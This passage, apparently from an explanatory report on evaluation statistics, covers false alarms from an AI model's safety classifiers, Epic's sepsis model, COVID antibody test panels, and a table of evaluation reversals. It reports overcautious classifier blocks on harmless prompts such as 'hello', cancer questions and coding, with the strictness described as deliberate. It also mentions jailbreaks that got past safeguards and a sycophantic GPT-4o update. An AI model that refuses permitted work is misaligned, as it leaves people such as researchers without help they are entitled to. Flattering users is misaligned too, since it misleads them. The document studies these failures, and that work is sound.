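Users complained at once. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who wrote that the classifiers treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Other users filed bug reports about blocks on harmless messages, a résumé and laboratory management software.

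These complaints are consistent with the figure. Anthropic had announced that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back. If 3% of sessions involve those subjects and 95% of them fall back, compared with 1.5% of other sessions, the overall share is 4.3%. The company's statement would then be true, even though a biologist could hardly use the model. The complaints also can't show how common false alarms were, because users rarely report that nothing went wrong.

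Ordinary users may also have encountered the classifiers more often than a reader would expect from the "under 5%" figure. If each session independently has a 5% chance of a fallback, someone who starts 20 sessions has a 64% chance of at least one fallback.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the classifiers disrupted independent tests of Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those diverted to it, for a combined 22.0%. These figures imply that about 15% of the tasks were diverted, three times the ceiling Anthropic gave for average sessions. The classifiers were the same, but the test had a different mix of tasks from those sessions.

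Anthropic made its first correction within days. Besides the announced classifiers, Fable 5 had hidden limits on requests for help with developing advanced AI models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that hidden safeguards can be narrower, and so raise very few false positives, because attackers can't probe them. It called the choice to hide the limits "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible. It also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

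Hidden blocks also keep users from reporting false alarms, because someone who gets a worse answer doesn't know why. A lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that false alarms are rare.

Anthropic introduced a new classifier after researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The company didn't say how much more often. Anthropic judged that the technique was minor and exposed only routine defensive work, so the Amazon finding didn't overturn the launch claim that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

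The retrained biology classifier arrived in August. In the example above, its 85% cut in biology fallbacks would lower the overall share of sessions with a fallback from 4.3% to 1.9%, and the share for biologists from 95% to about 14%. Professional researchers would probably gain less than this average, because Anthropic still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

The company says it deliberately made the original classifiers strict, which let it release the model weeks or months earlier. By its account, it changed the classifiers because it could now make finer distinctions, and the June figure was never shown to be wrong.

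### A sepsis model developed on 405,000 hospital encounters

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, built a model that uses patients' records to warn staff of sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals have since used the model or its successor.

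In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model. They used records of adults admitted to the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers called this "substantially worse" than the performance Epic had reported.

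*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the model had 33% recall and 12% precision for admitted patients. At Michigan's prevalence, 70 of every 1,000 hospital stays would involve sepsis. At those rates, the model would flag 23 of the 70, miss 47, and raise about 170 false alarms.

Chance can't explain the difference. An AUROC of about 0.8 measured on 405,000 encounters would have a confidence interval of roughly ±0.003 if 7% of them involved sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers attributed the difference mainly to the reference label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The researchers considered that definition imprecise and also disagreed with Epic about when sepsis begins.

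The time of onset matters because a warning is useful only if it comes before doctors know about the sepsis. The model's inputs include medication records, so its score may rise after a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a drug. A test that ignores timing could count this as a successful prediction, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. For a harm detector, the equivalent would be flagging a message after other users have reported it.

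Epic later released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. These figures can't be compared directly with the first version's 0.63 because they come from different hospitals and studies. Measuring the improvement would require running both versions on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis. The study also found low precision, many alerts and large differences between institutions, and it recommends that each hospital run its own validation.

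The second version scores a patient many times during a hospital stay, so the result also depends on whether each stay or each prediction counts as one item. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUROC of 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. Precision fell from 14.5% per stay to about 4% per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-prediction figures are closer to what a nurse who has to answer every alert experiences.

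The same choice arises for a chatbot's detector, which may check every message in a conversation. A detector that flags a harmful conversation at its tenth message gets full credit if the tester scores whole conversations, though the user may already have received nine harmful replies.

### Thirty positive samples and eighty negative

In 2020, US government scientists checked many COVID-19 antibody tests on a panel of about 30 positive blood samples and 80 negative ones. People used these tests to find out whether they had been infected, and researchers used them to estimate how far the virus had spread.

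Suppose a test gets 27 of the 30 positive samples right and 78 of the 80 negative ones. Its recall is 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 74% to 97%. Its false-positive rate is 2.5%, with an interval from 0.7% to 8.7%. Even if the test got every sample right, the intervals would include a recall as low as 89% and a false-positive rate as high as 4.6%.

On the panel, 27 of the test's 29 positive results are correct, so its precision is 93%. Where few people have had the virus, the uncertainty about false positives matters much more:

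| Share of people with antibodies | Precision at a 2.5% false-positive rate | Precision if the rate is anywhere from 8.7% to 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 72% to 97% |
| 5% | 65% | 35% to 87% |
| 1% | 27% | 9% to 57% |

The table holds recall at 90%, so it understates the uncertainty. In the bottom row, the chance that someone who tests positive has antibodies could be anywhere from less than 10% to more than 50%. In a survey where 1% of people have antibodies, about 3.4% would test positive, so researchers who didn't correct for false positives would report more than three times the true share.

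Panels of this size also make it easy to approve a poor test by luck. A test with a true false-positive rate of 5% would make two or fewer errors on 80 negative samples 23% of the time. It could then seem as good as a test with half that rate, and wider use would probably expose the difference.

The panel's estimate of recall could also be too high for people with mild infections, if most of its positive samples came from people who had been seriously ill and such people have more antibodies. No confidence interval would reflect this error.

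### Which reversals a larger sample would have prevented

| Early result | Later evidence | Main cause of the difference | Would a larger sample have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 people found no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's prototype | One turned up in a public trial | Possibly luck, and a different test | Partly |
| A bounty program found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage cascade | Outside experts found some | Participants unlike the most skilled attackers | Only if it included such experts |
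| Classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 points | 3.4 points on chemistry conversations | An average over unlike users | Only if split by subject |
| Users liked the GPT-4o update | The model was sycophantic | A quantity nobody measured | No |
| Fable 5's classifiers fired in under 5% of sessions | Biologists found the model hard to use | An average over unlike users, and a deliberate choice | No |
| Epic's sepsis model did well on its own data | AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan | Different definition and timing of sepsis | No |
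| An antibody test did well on 110 samples | Precision could be far lower in use | Luck, and higher prevalence on the panel | Yes, for the luck |

Antibody tests are the clearest case for using more samples. Testing 8,000 negative samples instead of 80, with the same share of errors, would narrow the interval for the false-positive rate from 0.7%–8.7% to 2.2%–2.9%. A larger red team would also have helped Anthropic. If each member had a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a team of 1,000 would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one.

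For GPT-4o and the sepsis model, a larger sample of the same kind would have given almost the same result with a narrower confidence interval. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy, and Epic needed a better definition of sepsis. Both changes would have been useful even with a few hundred examples, because the faults were large.

A large random sample includes enough chemists or biologists to reveal problems that an overall average hides, but only if someone analyzes those groups separately. OpenAI's abuse-image classifier, which had low recall for images of Black children, was a similar case. But testing on more published prompts might not have revealed which detectors would change rank on newly written prompts.

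None of these cases clearly shows attackers adapting to a detector after its release. The public trial of February 2025 comes closest, because the classifiers stayed the same while participants had a week to learn from their failures. But Anthropic's results can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of the growing number of attempts.

The table probably makes luck look rarer than it is. Journalists and researchers write about failures that affect many people or embarrass a large company. An operator who picks the worse of two detectors because of a lucky test usually has no reason to check, and goes on using it. In the running example, with 100 harmful items per detector, the worse detector comes out ahead almost one time in five. Few of those mistakes would become known, because the rejected detector never screens any traffic.
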